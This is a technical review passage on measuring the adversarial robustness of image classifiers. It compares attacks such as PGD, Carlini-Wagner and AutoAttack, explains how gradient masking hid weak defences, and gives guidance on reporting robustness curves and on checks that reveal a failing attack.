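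Targeting several classes neither helped nor hurt Auto-PGD much on average, because the attempts shared the same 2,000 passes. In L2, it raised the score from 96.0% to 97.5% on the network trained with data augmentation, but lowered it from 96.6% to 92.0% on the one trained with confidence calibration. Restarts can lower the score for the same reason. In L1, Auto-PGD scored about 91% in its original code and 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute this difference to ART's five random starts, which used up the passes before the search could reach small budgets.

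FAB was also inconsistent. The AdvLib version scored between 86% and 98% on four of the networks in both L2 and L∞, but about 1% on k-winners-take-all, whose erratic gradients make linear estimates of the boundary useless. No attack averaged 100% in any norm, which is one reason to combine several.

Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its size does not determine the step length, and none of the winning attacks uses a fixed step length. PGD rescales the gradient but keeps the step length fixed, while Auto-PGD rescales the gradient and varies the step length. Carlini-Wagner's optimiser, Adam, adapts its steps, but the attack adds the gradients of the loss and the distance, so their relative sizes still matter. These differences fit the ranking but do not prove what caused it, since the attacks also differ in other ways.

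*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of the same experiments, names four attacks that consistently did best: DDN, Auto-PGD, PDPGD and σ-zero. PDPGD minimises the distance by a different optimisation method, and σ-zero minimises the number of changed pixels. Neither standard PGD nor Carlini-Wagner is on the list.

### Whether Carlini-Wagner wins by using more computation

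Carlini-Wagner may find closer examples partly because evaluators let it run for longer. Carlini and Wagner estimate that their attacks were about ten times slower than the iterative method. In AttackBench, where both attacks had the same number of passes, Carlini-Wagner had no advantage over PGD in L2 and did far worse in L∞. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, it often needed several hundred model evaluations to come close to its final L2 distance, while the boundary-following attack needed 10 to 20. An evaluator with a small compute budget therefore has little reason to choose Carlini-Wagner.

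But more computation does not always let PGD catch up. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* gives the running times for 1,000 images:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 944 s | 3,691 s |
| PGD, 100 starts at each of five budgets | 3,825 s | 31,900 s |
| FAB, 10 starts | 161 s | 1,209 s |
| FAB, 100 starts | 1,613 s | 12,093 s |

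On CIFAR-10, PGD took almost nine times as long as Carlini-Wagner and still did much worse on the defended networks at large L2 budgets. Skipping images that PGD had already broken at a smaller budget would have saved some of that time, but it would not have made the attack stronger. The extra starts didn't help much either. At a budget of 1.25, they lowered the accuracy of the network trained in L∞ from 34.6% to 33.2%, while Carlini-Wagner lowered it to 12.0%.

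On the MNIST threshold network, extra computation did change which attack was stronger. At an L2 budget of 3, PGD with one start reduced accuracy to 59.8%, while Carlini-Wagner reduced it to 46.8%. With 100 starts, PGD reduced accuracy to 13.4% but took about four times as long as Carlini-Wagner.

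## What a failed attack shows about a defence

Most papers on defences attack the new model and report the accuracy that is left. For a single image, the reasoning behind that figure is:

1. The attack found no adversarial example within ε.
2. If there were one, the attack would have found it.
3. So the model is robust on this image at ε.

The first statement reports an experimental result. The argument depends on the second, which is about both the attack and the model, so it can be true of an attack on one network but not of the same attack on another.

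A defence can make the second statement false without moving the decision boundary. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that rounds its logits very finely. In the earlier linear example, the true class leads by 1 − 3δ_1 − 4δ_2 and the minimal L2 distance is 0.2. Rounding each logit to the nearest thousandth changes the lead by at most 0.001 and the minimal distance by at most 0.0002. But the rounded logits are constant between jumps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere, and neither PGD nor Carlini-Wagner moves from its starting point. An attacker who makes small trial changes to the pixels and watches the logits would still find the boundary.

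For a whole test set, let C be the clean accuracy, R the true robust accuracy at ε, and m the share of correctly classified but breakable images on which the attack fails. Then

measured accuracy = R + m · (C − R)

The usual inference assumes that m is zero. If C is 90%, a measured accuracy of 30% could mean that R is 30% and the attack missed nothing, or that R is 10% and the attack missed a quarter of the breakable images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

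### Uniform and uneven errors

An attack that overestimates distances can still measure the benefit of a defence correctly, provided it overestimates them by the same factor on the plain and the defended model. In each row below, the attack reports an average distance of 0.03 on the plain model and 0.09 on the defended one, a threefold improvement:

| True distance, plain | Overestimated by | True distance, defended | Overestimated by | True improvement |
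|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.5 times | 0.06 | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 0.02 | 1.5 times | 0.03 | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.02 | 1.5 times | 0.02 | 4.5 times | none |

In the first row, the percentage error is the same for both networks, so it doesn't change the ratio. The exact-solver study in the last section found something similar, with Carlini-Wagner's error at about 12% on both networks. In the second row, half of the apparent improvement factor comes from the attack's error, and in the third row all of it does.

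When robustness is measured as accuracy at a fixed budget, even overestimating every distance by the same factor can inflate the gain from a defence. Suppose that the minimal distances of five images are all 0.005 on the plain model, but 0.01, 0.025, 0.025, 0.04 and 0.06 on the defended one. At ε = 0.031, the true robust accuracies are 0% and 40%. An attack that overestimates every distance by a factor of 1.5 still gives 0% for the plain model but 80% for the defended one, because the two distances of 0.025 become 0.0375 and exceed the budget, while the plain model's distances remain well below it.

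Uneven errors can also work against a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot-mark classifiers whose confidence after training was often exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other, so rounding left the attacks with zero gradients. A modified DLR loss fixed this. If an undefended model has this fault and the defended one doesn't, the comparison understates what the defence adds.

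### Nine defences from one conference

The best-known test of the second premise is that of Athalye and colleagues, who examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Seven of them relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. The attackers broke six of the seven completely and one partly, without exceeding the limits that the defenders had set. These are four of them:

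| Defence | First attack | Accuracy | Stronger attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Gradient steps on the encoded pixels | 50% | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations, ImageNet | Strongest attack in the original paper | over 60% | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Attack on a few fixed random patterns | 32.8% | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Attacks that did not differentiate through the defence | 46% | BPDA | 9% |

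Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with steps that have no useful gradient. The attacker runs the network unchanged in the forward pass, but replaces the step with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns a pixel of 0.66 into six ones followed by four zeros. Small changes to the pixel don't change the code, so the gradient is zero. The substitute rises gradually from 0 to 1 at each threshold. For defences that clean up an image before classifying it, the substitute can be the identity function, since the cleaned image resembles the original.

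Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles a defence's randomness by computing the gradient under many random draws and following the average. The developers of random resizing and padding had considered an attack over many patterns and called it computationally impossible. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units in the network, was originally evaluated with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients per step and fixing a numerical instability reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031.

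All of these failures come from masked gradients. Carlini-Wagner alone would not have exposed them, because it differentiates through the same network as PGD and would have produced the same zero or noisy gradients. Athalye and colleagues did use its L2 objective against some of the defences, but they computed the gradients with BPDA or EOT. They wrote that the choice of optimiser mattered far less than using an iterative attack.

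Defense-GAN, which replaces an MNIST image with a similar one from a generative model, was the only defence to be partly rather than fully broken. The attack succeeded on 45% of images. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and stronger attacks did not overturn their published claims. For one of them, cascade adversarial training, the published claim was only 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015, and it already came from a test with the Carlini-Wagner attack.

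### Logit pairing and the price of too few steps

Breaking adversarial logit pairing required no new kind of gradient. This defence adds a term to the adversarial training loss that pulls together the logits of a clean image and its attacked version. Its developers claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against attacks with randomly chosen target classes at an L∞ budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

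Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, started from the developers' evaluation code, which ran PGD for 20 steps. Raising this to 100 steps lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network predicted the attacker's chosen class on 98.6% of images. Plots of the loss around test images showed a bumpier surface than on an undefended network, and PGD needed more steps to get as far on the bumpier surface. The comparison with the developers' figure of 27.9% is weakened by their statement that their figures came from models they had not released.

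Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, avoid this problem by running weak and strong attacks on the same weights. A released logit-pairing model for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, kept 31.8% accuracy under ten steps of 2/255, but only 10.0% under 400 steps of 4/255, and 3.6% when the attack also had 100 random starts. An adversarially trained model without pairing fell from 25.5% to 16.3% under the same change, so the weaker attack had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

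Their MNIST results show the same unevenness across several kinds of training. The budget is 0.3, and clean logit pairing and logit squeezing are cheaper relatives of the defence that use no adversarial examples in training:

| Training | 40 steps of 0.01 | 200 steps of 0.2 | The same, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
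| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The first attack overstated the robustness of logit squeezing by at least 65.6 points and that of adversarial training by at least 7.2. In the last two rows, logit pairing appears to improve the result by 1.4 points under the first attack but worsens it by 2.3 points under the last. For the two methods that take little compute, about half of the drop came from longer runs with larger steps, and the rest came from the extra starts. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starts led to an adversarial example.

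Carlini-Wagner would probably have revealed the weakness of adversarial logit pairing, since it normally runs for thousands of iterations. On the logit-pairing network in the last section, its L2 distances were only about a tenth longer than those of the best attack. But neither of these two studies ran it, and because it follows a single path from near the clean image, it might have stalled on the MNIST models that required thousands of starts.

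### AutoAttack's retests

Croce and Hein ran a much larger retest in 2020 with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD on a DLR loss aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, a targeted version of FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. They used the same settings for all 49 deterministic models and made small changes for the 9 randomised ones.

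Of these 58 models, 57 scored lower than their developers had reported. The exception scored 0.03 points higher, and its developers had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts. Among the deterministic models, the median drop was 3.9 points, but 13 models lost more than 10 points and 8 lost more than 30. All 9 randomised models scored lower, 7 of them by more than 10 points.

Croce and Hein's runs of PGD with cross-entropy and with Carlini-Wagner's margin loss help to separate the causes. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at each defence's own budget, with 100 steps of ε/4 and five starts for PGD:

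| Defence | Reported | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 44.0 |
| Ensemble diversity | 30.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Restricted hidden space | 32.3 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 0.3 |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 31.4 | 85.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Manifold mapping (MNIST) | 64.3 | 20.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
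| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 66.8 | 55.3 | 36.6 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7 | 71.4 | 66.6 | 36.5 |

The original evaluation of ensemble diversity, discussed in the section on step size, used too few steps. Step length mattered for the defence that restricts the hidden space, where robust accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy was 17.0% with steps of ε/10 but 4.4% with steps of 2ε. Croce and Hein compare such huge steps to an informed random search and suspect that the defence makes the loss unsuitable for ordinary gradient steps.

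Attacks on the Max-Mahalanobis loss and manifold mapping failed because of the loss the attacks used. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the largest logit in the Max-Mahalanobis network tends to be near 0 and the others near −200, so the softmax leaves cross-entropy with no gradient. When they divided the logits by a constant, accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. They then minimised the distance between the network's features and the fixed point that represents each wrong class, which brought accuracy below 0.5%. They left open whether the margin loss would do as well, but Croce and Hein's result of 0.5% suggests that it does.

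Changing the loss was not enough against the last three defences in the table. One of them, k-winners-take-all, masks its gradients by design. Against the other two, feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, it helped to target a specific wrong class. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss left accuracy at 49.0% and 49.4% when it accepted any wrong class, but at 37.3% and 37.5% when it targeted nine classes in turn.

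The 13 models that lost more than 10 points give a rough idea of how many defences Carlini-Wagner's margin loss could have exposed. On six of them, PGD with this loss came within 6 points of AutoAttack. Cross-entropy did about as well on three of the six, so the margin loss made the difference only on the other three. On the remaining seven models, PGD with the margin loss left accuracy 14 to 39 points higher than AutoAttack did. The full Carlini-Wagner attack might have done better, since it can target each wrong class in turn, but Croce and Hein did not run it.

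### Attacks adapted to the defence

AutoAttack uses the same procedure for every model. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is fully specified, using everything known about it. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless used known techniques to break all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

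The loss of the k-winners-take-all defence is so erratic that the gradient at one point describes only a very small plateau. An adaptive attack on it therefore averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image and took 100 steps. This reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%. The developers' own evaluation had included the Carlini-Wagner attack, which did not expose the problem.

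Finding the nearest adversarial example can be the wrong aim. One defence adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if its logits change too much. It could detect Carlini-Wagner's examples because they lie just past the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label. It could also detect PGD's examples because their confidence is unusually high. Tramèr and colleagues instead changed the attacked image until its logits, averaged over the noise, matched those of a clean image from another class. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the defence detected none of its examples, despite a reported detection rate of 71.4%.

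In other cases, the Carlini-Wagner attack was sufficient once attackers applied it to the right function. The developers of a defence based on the Fourier transform had attacked only the classifier behind it. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the whole defence with the version of Carlini-Wagner that minimises the number of changed pixels. The median number of pixels changed was 14.8, compared with 15 on an undefended network.

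A defence that combines several networks through an error-correcting code had a reported accuracy of 57% at ε = 0.031. It computed logarithms and exponentials in a sequence that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary operations and using the margin loss brought accuracy below 20%. Running the attack from five starting points for each of nine target classes, and counting a success at any step, brought it below 5%.

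The published results for that defence included an accuracy of nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, which was already a sign that the attack was too weak. At this budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the model gives all of these identical images the same label. With ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 10%, so the attack must have missed adversarial examples for at least about 30% of the images.

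Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on an attacker's computation, because a defence has not increased robustness if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. They are clearly right when the claim is about minimal distance. A defender might still argue that there is some value in making attacks harder to run, for example when an attack needs 20,000 gradients per step. That is a separate claim and would need its own evidence, including how much effort the attack takes once somebody has written the code.

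### A defence from 2024

Better tools have not eliminated these problems. In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed "ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. It needed no adversarial training and did well under AutoAttack. Attacks on it also produced recognisable features of the target class, which many took as a sign of real robustness.

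Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over ten runs because the model is random:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
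| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and the margin loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best result from this attack and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

CrossMax, the rule that combines the layers, subtracts the highest scores within each layer and for each class, then takes the third-highest remaining score for every class. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with an average while searching for adversarial examples, then tested those examples on the real defence. Most of them transferred, which would not have happened if CrossMax had made the model robust, so it had mainly been masking the gradient. Randomness was the second cause of the apparent robustness. The margin loss was one of several changes in the last stage, and the results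 do not show how much it contributed alone.

By the earlier formula, AutoAttack missed at least 65% of the breakable CIFAR-10 images. A check of the second premise would have given a warning. This check retrains the last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. The attack found an adversarial example in only 60% of cases.

The first version of the retest also contained an error. The attack ran in stages and measured each stage's perturbation from the image the previous stage had produced, so the total perturbation could reach ten times the budget. Fort found the mistake, and in the corrected version the attackers saved the finished images and checked them with a separate program. The retest covers only models that the official code can produce, because the developers had not released their larger, adversarially trained versions.

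*Keep It Real* (2025) found a similar contrast among defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. With the compression model Hyperprior, accuracy was 78.84% under PGD with the true gradients but only 48.76% under PGD without them. This is a sign of gradient masking, since more information should not weaken an attack. BPDA with the identity function reduced accuracy to 10.94%, and BPDA with a small network trained to imitate the compression reduced it to 0.98%. Compression models whose reconstructions looked more realistic lost little accuracy under the same adapted attacks.

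### Where PGD's figure holds up

For many adversarially trained models, years of stronger attacks have lowered measured accuracy only a little. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for a large network with a recent addition to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the network kept 52.70% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, 51.07% under 100 steps, 52.22% under PGD with the margin loss, and 48.10% under the strongest combination of attacks. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 25.84%, 24.53%, 25.42% and 22.07%. If the combined attacks found every adversarial example, 20-step PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 points on CIFAR-100.

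There is some evidence that strong attacks come close to measuring a model's true robustness. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024), a stronger version of AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network only from 52.50% to 52.45%, but it took about 9 points off SODEF, a defence that acts while the model is in use. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, an attack that optimises a margin for each wrong class separately, matched AutoAttack on leading models from RobustBench. But this agreement is only indirect support, since both attacks follow gradients and could miss the same examples.

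One MNIST model, whose training made verification possible, has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3. Croce and Hein measured 93.96% with AutoAttack. The true value lies between the two, so AutoAttack's figure is at most 0.64 points too high. PGD with cross-entropy gave 95.23%, which is at most 1.91 points too high. Yet PGD missed between 29% and 38% of the correctly classified images that had an adversarial example. The error in accuracy is small because few correctly classified images had one.

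The gap between PGD and AutoAttack also separates the two groups of models quite well. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) compared the two attacks on a small sample of CIFAR-10 images. For nine published defences without signs of masking, accuracy was 1 to 8 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. For feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, it was 28.5 and 34.5 points higher. Doubling the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy under PGD by only 3.5 points for adversarial interpolation, but by more than 25 points for most of the nine.

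An error of 4 points in robust accuracy can change the order of defences with similar scores. In Gomes's sample, one defence scored 66.5% and another 65.0% under PGD, but under AutoAttack the first scored 58.5% and the second 61.5%. An error of that size would not confuse the best models with the worst in a list with a wide range of scores. The ten RobustBench models in *Auto-ART* (2026) range from 43.21% to 70.69% at 8/255, and those in *VanillaBench* (2026) range from 27% to 64%.

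Adversarial training is also no guarantee that the gap is small. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation are themselves variants of it.

### Training with PGD and testing with it

PGD can be good enough for training but too weak for testing. In training, it only has to supply images with a high enough loss to improve the weights. If it misses some adversarial examples, the network may end up less robust, but a later test can measure that. In testing, if PGD fails to find an adversarial example that exists for an image, the image is counted as correctly classified under attack, and the reported accuracy is too high.

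Training against attacks that need little compute can produce useful models. One network in Croce and Hein's retest was trained against a single gradient step from a random start, and it kept 43.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. The larger network of Mądry and colleagues, trained against several PGD steps, kept 44.0%. Gomes trained a small network against seven PGD steps at 8/255, and it had 29.5% accuracy under a longer PGD attack and 27.5% under AutoAttack.

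The network may instead learn to mask its gradients, as the MNIST threshold network did. Gomes also trained a network with single FGSM steps at 16/255. It correctly classified 71% of clean images and 77% of images attacked with FGSM at 8/255, but none of those attacked with PGD. An attack should not make images easier to classify, so the network had evidently learned to exploit FGSM. A developer who used FGSM for both training and testing would have reported 77% accuracy under attack.

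Developers also use attacks to decide when to stop training, because robust accuracy on test images can peak and then fall while training continues. For this purpose, the attack's error only needs to stay about the same from one saved version of the network to the next. PGD often meets that condition, but FGSM may not. In another of Gomes's runs, at 8/255, training collapsed into the same kind of masking, and the network had 73% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

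A weak training attack can also make adversarial training less effective. Athalye and colleagues tested a network with thermometer encoding that its developers had trained against seven steps of their own attack. It had 80% accuracy under that attack and 30% under BPDA, whereas adversarial training without the encoding gave 47%. The developers had already found that adversarial images made using a different network lowered its accuracy to 67%, which was evidence that their own attack was missing adversarial examples.

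## How to report the robustness of a defended model

An evaluator can report a result as an upper bound, so that it stays true when someone finds a stronger attack. For example, Scionis and colleagues' result for an adversarially trained network can be written as "On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, robust accuracy is at most 51.0% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, measured with AutoAttack." If the report said only "The model has 51.0% robust accuracy", it would become false as soon as another attack broke one more image. Naming the attack also helps readers judge how tight the bound is. On the MNIST threshold network, Carlini-Wagner gives a median L2 distance of at most 3.24, and the boundary-following attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* gives at most 1.15. Both bounds are correct, but the second is tighter.

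The number of test images belongs in the same sentence as the accuracy. When accuracy is near 50%, its standard error is 5 percentage points on 100 images and 1.6 points on 1,000, so a three-point gap between two models tested on 100 images could easily be due to chance.

### The smallest distance for each image

Different attacks fail on different images. An evaluator who has run several should therefore keep, for each image, the smallest distance that any of them found. Here are the L2 distances from two attacks on three images:

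| | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Image 2 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Image 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average distance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy at ε = 0.2 | 67% | 67% | 33% |

Each attack alone gives an average distance of 0.25 and an accuracy of 67%, so choosing between them makes no difference. Taking the minimum distance for each image lowers the average by a third and halves the accuracy. The result is still a valid upper bound because every entry in the table is an upper bound for its image.

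In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a widely used set of guidelines, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend reporting this minimum rather than separate averages for each attack. They add that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result. The difference was modest in the MNIST tests of Schott and colleagues. At an L2 budget of 1.5, the undefended network had 13% accuracy under the strongest attack and 8% under all attacks combined. The threshold network had 37% and 35%.

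The minimum can also be used to compare two models when model A does better under one attack and model B under another. The evaluator runs the same attacks on both models and compares the combined results. Running extra attacks on only one model would be unfair, because an extra attack can lower that model's measured robustness but never raise it.

### Failed attacks, means and medians

Schott and colleagues count an image that the model already misclassifies as distance 0 and a failed attack as infinite distance. A single failure then makes the mean infinite. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* avoids this by averaging only over the successes, but this can make a weak attack look strong. Suppose one attack finds distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0 on five images, and a second attack matches it on the first three but fails on the other two.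 The first attack's mean is 0.5. The second's mean over its successes is 0.2, although it never found a closer adversarial example than the first did.

The median is 0.3 for both attacks. The second attack's failures don't improve its score, but they can't be seen in the median either, so the evaluator should also report how many there were. If an attack fails on more than half of the images, the median is infinite, as *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) points out. Schott and colleagues got this result when they attacked the threshold network with a single L2 gradient step.

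A very large median distance is also a warning that the attack may be overestimating the distance to adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues note that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar digit of another class is less than 9. DeepFool's median on the threshold network was 9.0, so replacing each digit with the most similar one from another class would have worked at least as well.

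When misclassified images count as distance 0, the median distance is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. It doesn't show how accuracy changes at smaller or larger budgets. In L2, the threshold network had a higher median than Binary ABS, the model that turns pixels black or white (1.4 against 1.3), but it had lower accuracy at a budget of 1.5 (35% against 39%).

### The robustness curve

The robustness curve plots robust accuracy against ε, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose one summary. The evaluator can draw it from the smallest distances found. In the three-image example, the combined curve starts at 100%, drops to 67% at 0.10 and to 33% at 0.15, and reaches zero at 0.25. It shows the accuracy at any budget and crosses 50% at the median distance, 0.15. The area under it is the mean distance, 0.17.

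Robust accuracy at one ε is a single point on this curve. It can answer a question about that budget, such as whether a model meets a fixed requirement at 8/255, but it does not show how quickly accuracy falls at larger budgets. The ranking of two models can also reverse at larger budgets, as it did for the threshold network and Binary ABS between L∞ budgets of 0.30 and 0.35.

### The attack pool in *Adversarial Frontiers*

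*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis et al., July 2026) replaces the test at a single perturbation budget with a curve from a pool of minimum-norm attacks. The pool contains seven attacks, among them DDN, FMN, σ-zero and a converted Auto-PGD. Each attack also runs against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, and most run from five random starts. Each run may use up to 1,000 queries (forward and backward passes). The smallest distance found for each image across the whole pool gives the curve, called the attack frontier.

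The converted Auto-PGD, introduced in the section on PGD's fixed radius, adjusts its radius during the run much as FMN does. It also scales the step length with the radius. At checkpoints, it halves the step length and restarts from the closest adversarial example it has found.

Running the whole pool takes too much computation for routine use, so Scionis and colleagues selected smaller sets of attacks. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds or extends the run that most improves the AttackBench score per extra query. Using 17 defended models, they built sets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. In the largest sets, the converted Auto-PGD receives 9,000 of the 12,000 queries in L1, 7,500 in L∞ and 2,900 in L2. PGD's steps evidently work well for finding close examples once the radius can change.

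They then compared the sets with AutoAttack on 13 held-out defences. The table gives the results for 12,000 queries. The first two columns of figures are average AttackBench scores in per cent, and the last two count the models on which the set was at least as strong as AutoAttack:

| Norm | AutoAttack | Minimum-norm set | At least as strong over the whole curve | At least as strong at the standard budget |
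|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 97.1 | 99.6 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 99.2 | 99.6 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The advantage is clearest in L2, where even the 4,000-query set did at least as well as AutoAttack over the whole curve on 12 of the 13 models. At the standard L∞ budget, AutoAttack was stronger on eight models, though by less than a point each time. An evaluator who wants the tightest bound at 8/255 should run both and count an image as broken if either succeeds.

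The whole-curve comparison is also somewhat unfavourable to AutoAttack. Its curve joins results at ten budgets with straight lines, and it is measured against a frontier made up of the pool's best results. AutoAttack is not in the pool, so an example that only AutoAttack found would not move the frontier. A new attack could also lower the frontier. All the attacks in the pool follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients.

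They also ranked the defences with AutoAttack at ten budgets. In L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. In L∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some of this movement is unsurprising, because at very small budgets the ranking mostly follows clean accuracy. In L∞, they found only one pair of models whose order changed only at budgets above the standard one.

To rank models without choosing ε, they divide the area under each model's curve by the area for an imaginary model whose distance for each image is the largest that any tested model achieved. The score is a ratio of two mean distances. On CIFAR-10 in L∞, the top model, by Gowal and colleagues, scored 87.7%, although two others were more accurate at 8/255 (67.8% against 66.5%). In L2, a model by Maini and colleagues scored 60.4% and one by Wang and colleagues 59.5%, although the second was 12 points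 more accurate at the usual budget of 0.5. The score depends on which models are in the comparison, and large distances can outweigh a weakness at small budgets. For a particular range of budgets, the curves over that range are a better guide.

To save computation, Scionis and colleagues suggest testing a new model with the 4,000-query set first. If its curve already lies below an established model's 12,000-query curve, more queries cannot reverse the result, because they can only lower the new curve. This does not prove that the new model is less robust, since both curves are upper bounds.

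### Checks that reveal a failing attack

An attack that works properly cannot produce certain results, and an evaluator can check for them without knowing the true distances to the adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues collected many such checks in their guidelines.

Accuracy should reach zero once ε is large enough. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so if accuracy stays above zero, the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist. The guidelines therefore recommend extending the robustness curve until the attack succeeds 100% of the time. Accuracy should also never rise with ε, because every perturbation allowed at a smaller ε is also allowed at a larger one.

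Doubling the number of steps should not lower the model's accuracy under attack. If it does, the attack had not converged, and the accuracy it measured depends partly on how many steps the evaluator ran. The guidelines note that attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255 usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but that one defence required a million. PGD should also do at least as well as FGSM, since it can correct its direction after every step.

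Gradient-free attacks should not beat gradient attacks, because an attacker with the gradient has more information. If the Boundary Attack or random noise breaks an image that PGD does not, the gradient is probably misleading. The evaluator should compare the attacks image by image, because an average can hide such cases. The evaluator can also test the defended model on adversarial examples made on a similar undefended model. Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because gradient-free attacks can also fail, especially against randomised models.

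Carlini and colleagues warn against treating the checklist as a procedure. They say its items are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that evaluators should also design an attack for the specific defence.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues turned several of these ideas into six automatic indicators, described in a 2022 conference paper:

| Warning sign | Test | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is exactly zero or the software returns an error | Use BPDA or a loss on the logits |
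| Unstable loss | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average gradients over many points |
| Lost success | The attack met an adversarial example but returned a correctly classified point | Keep the best point |
| Unfinished search | At least 1% of the improvement in the best loss came in the last ten steps | Use more steps or change their length |
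| Failed transfer | The example fools a simplified copy but not the real defence | Attack the complete defence |
| Failure without a budget | The attack finds nothing even with unlimited ε | Change the loss |

The evaluator applies the first two tests to a few images before the attack and the next three afterwards. If the attack still fails and none of these five tests has given a warning, the last test shows whether the attack is stuck.

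Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defences, at least six of which had flawed original evaluations. All seven triggered at least one indicator, while an undefended network and an adversarially trained one triggered none. Fixing the evaluations lowered accuracy under attack from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation, from 85% to 1% for a defence that compresses images, and from 75% to 3% for deep neural rejection, which can refuse to classify an image. Because Pintor and colleagues chose defences with known faults, their results do not show how often the indicators would miss an unknown fault.

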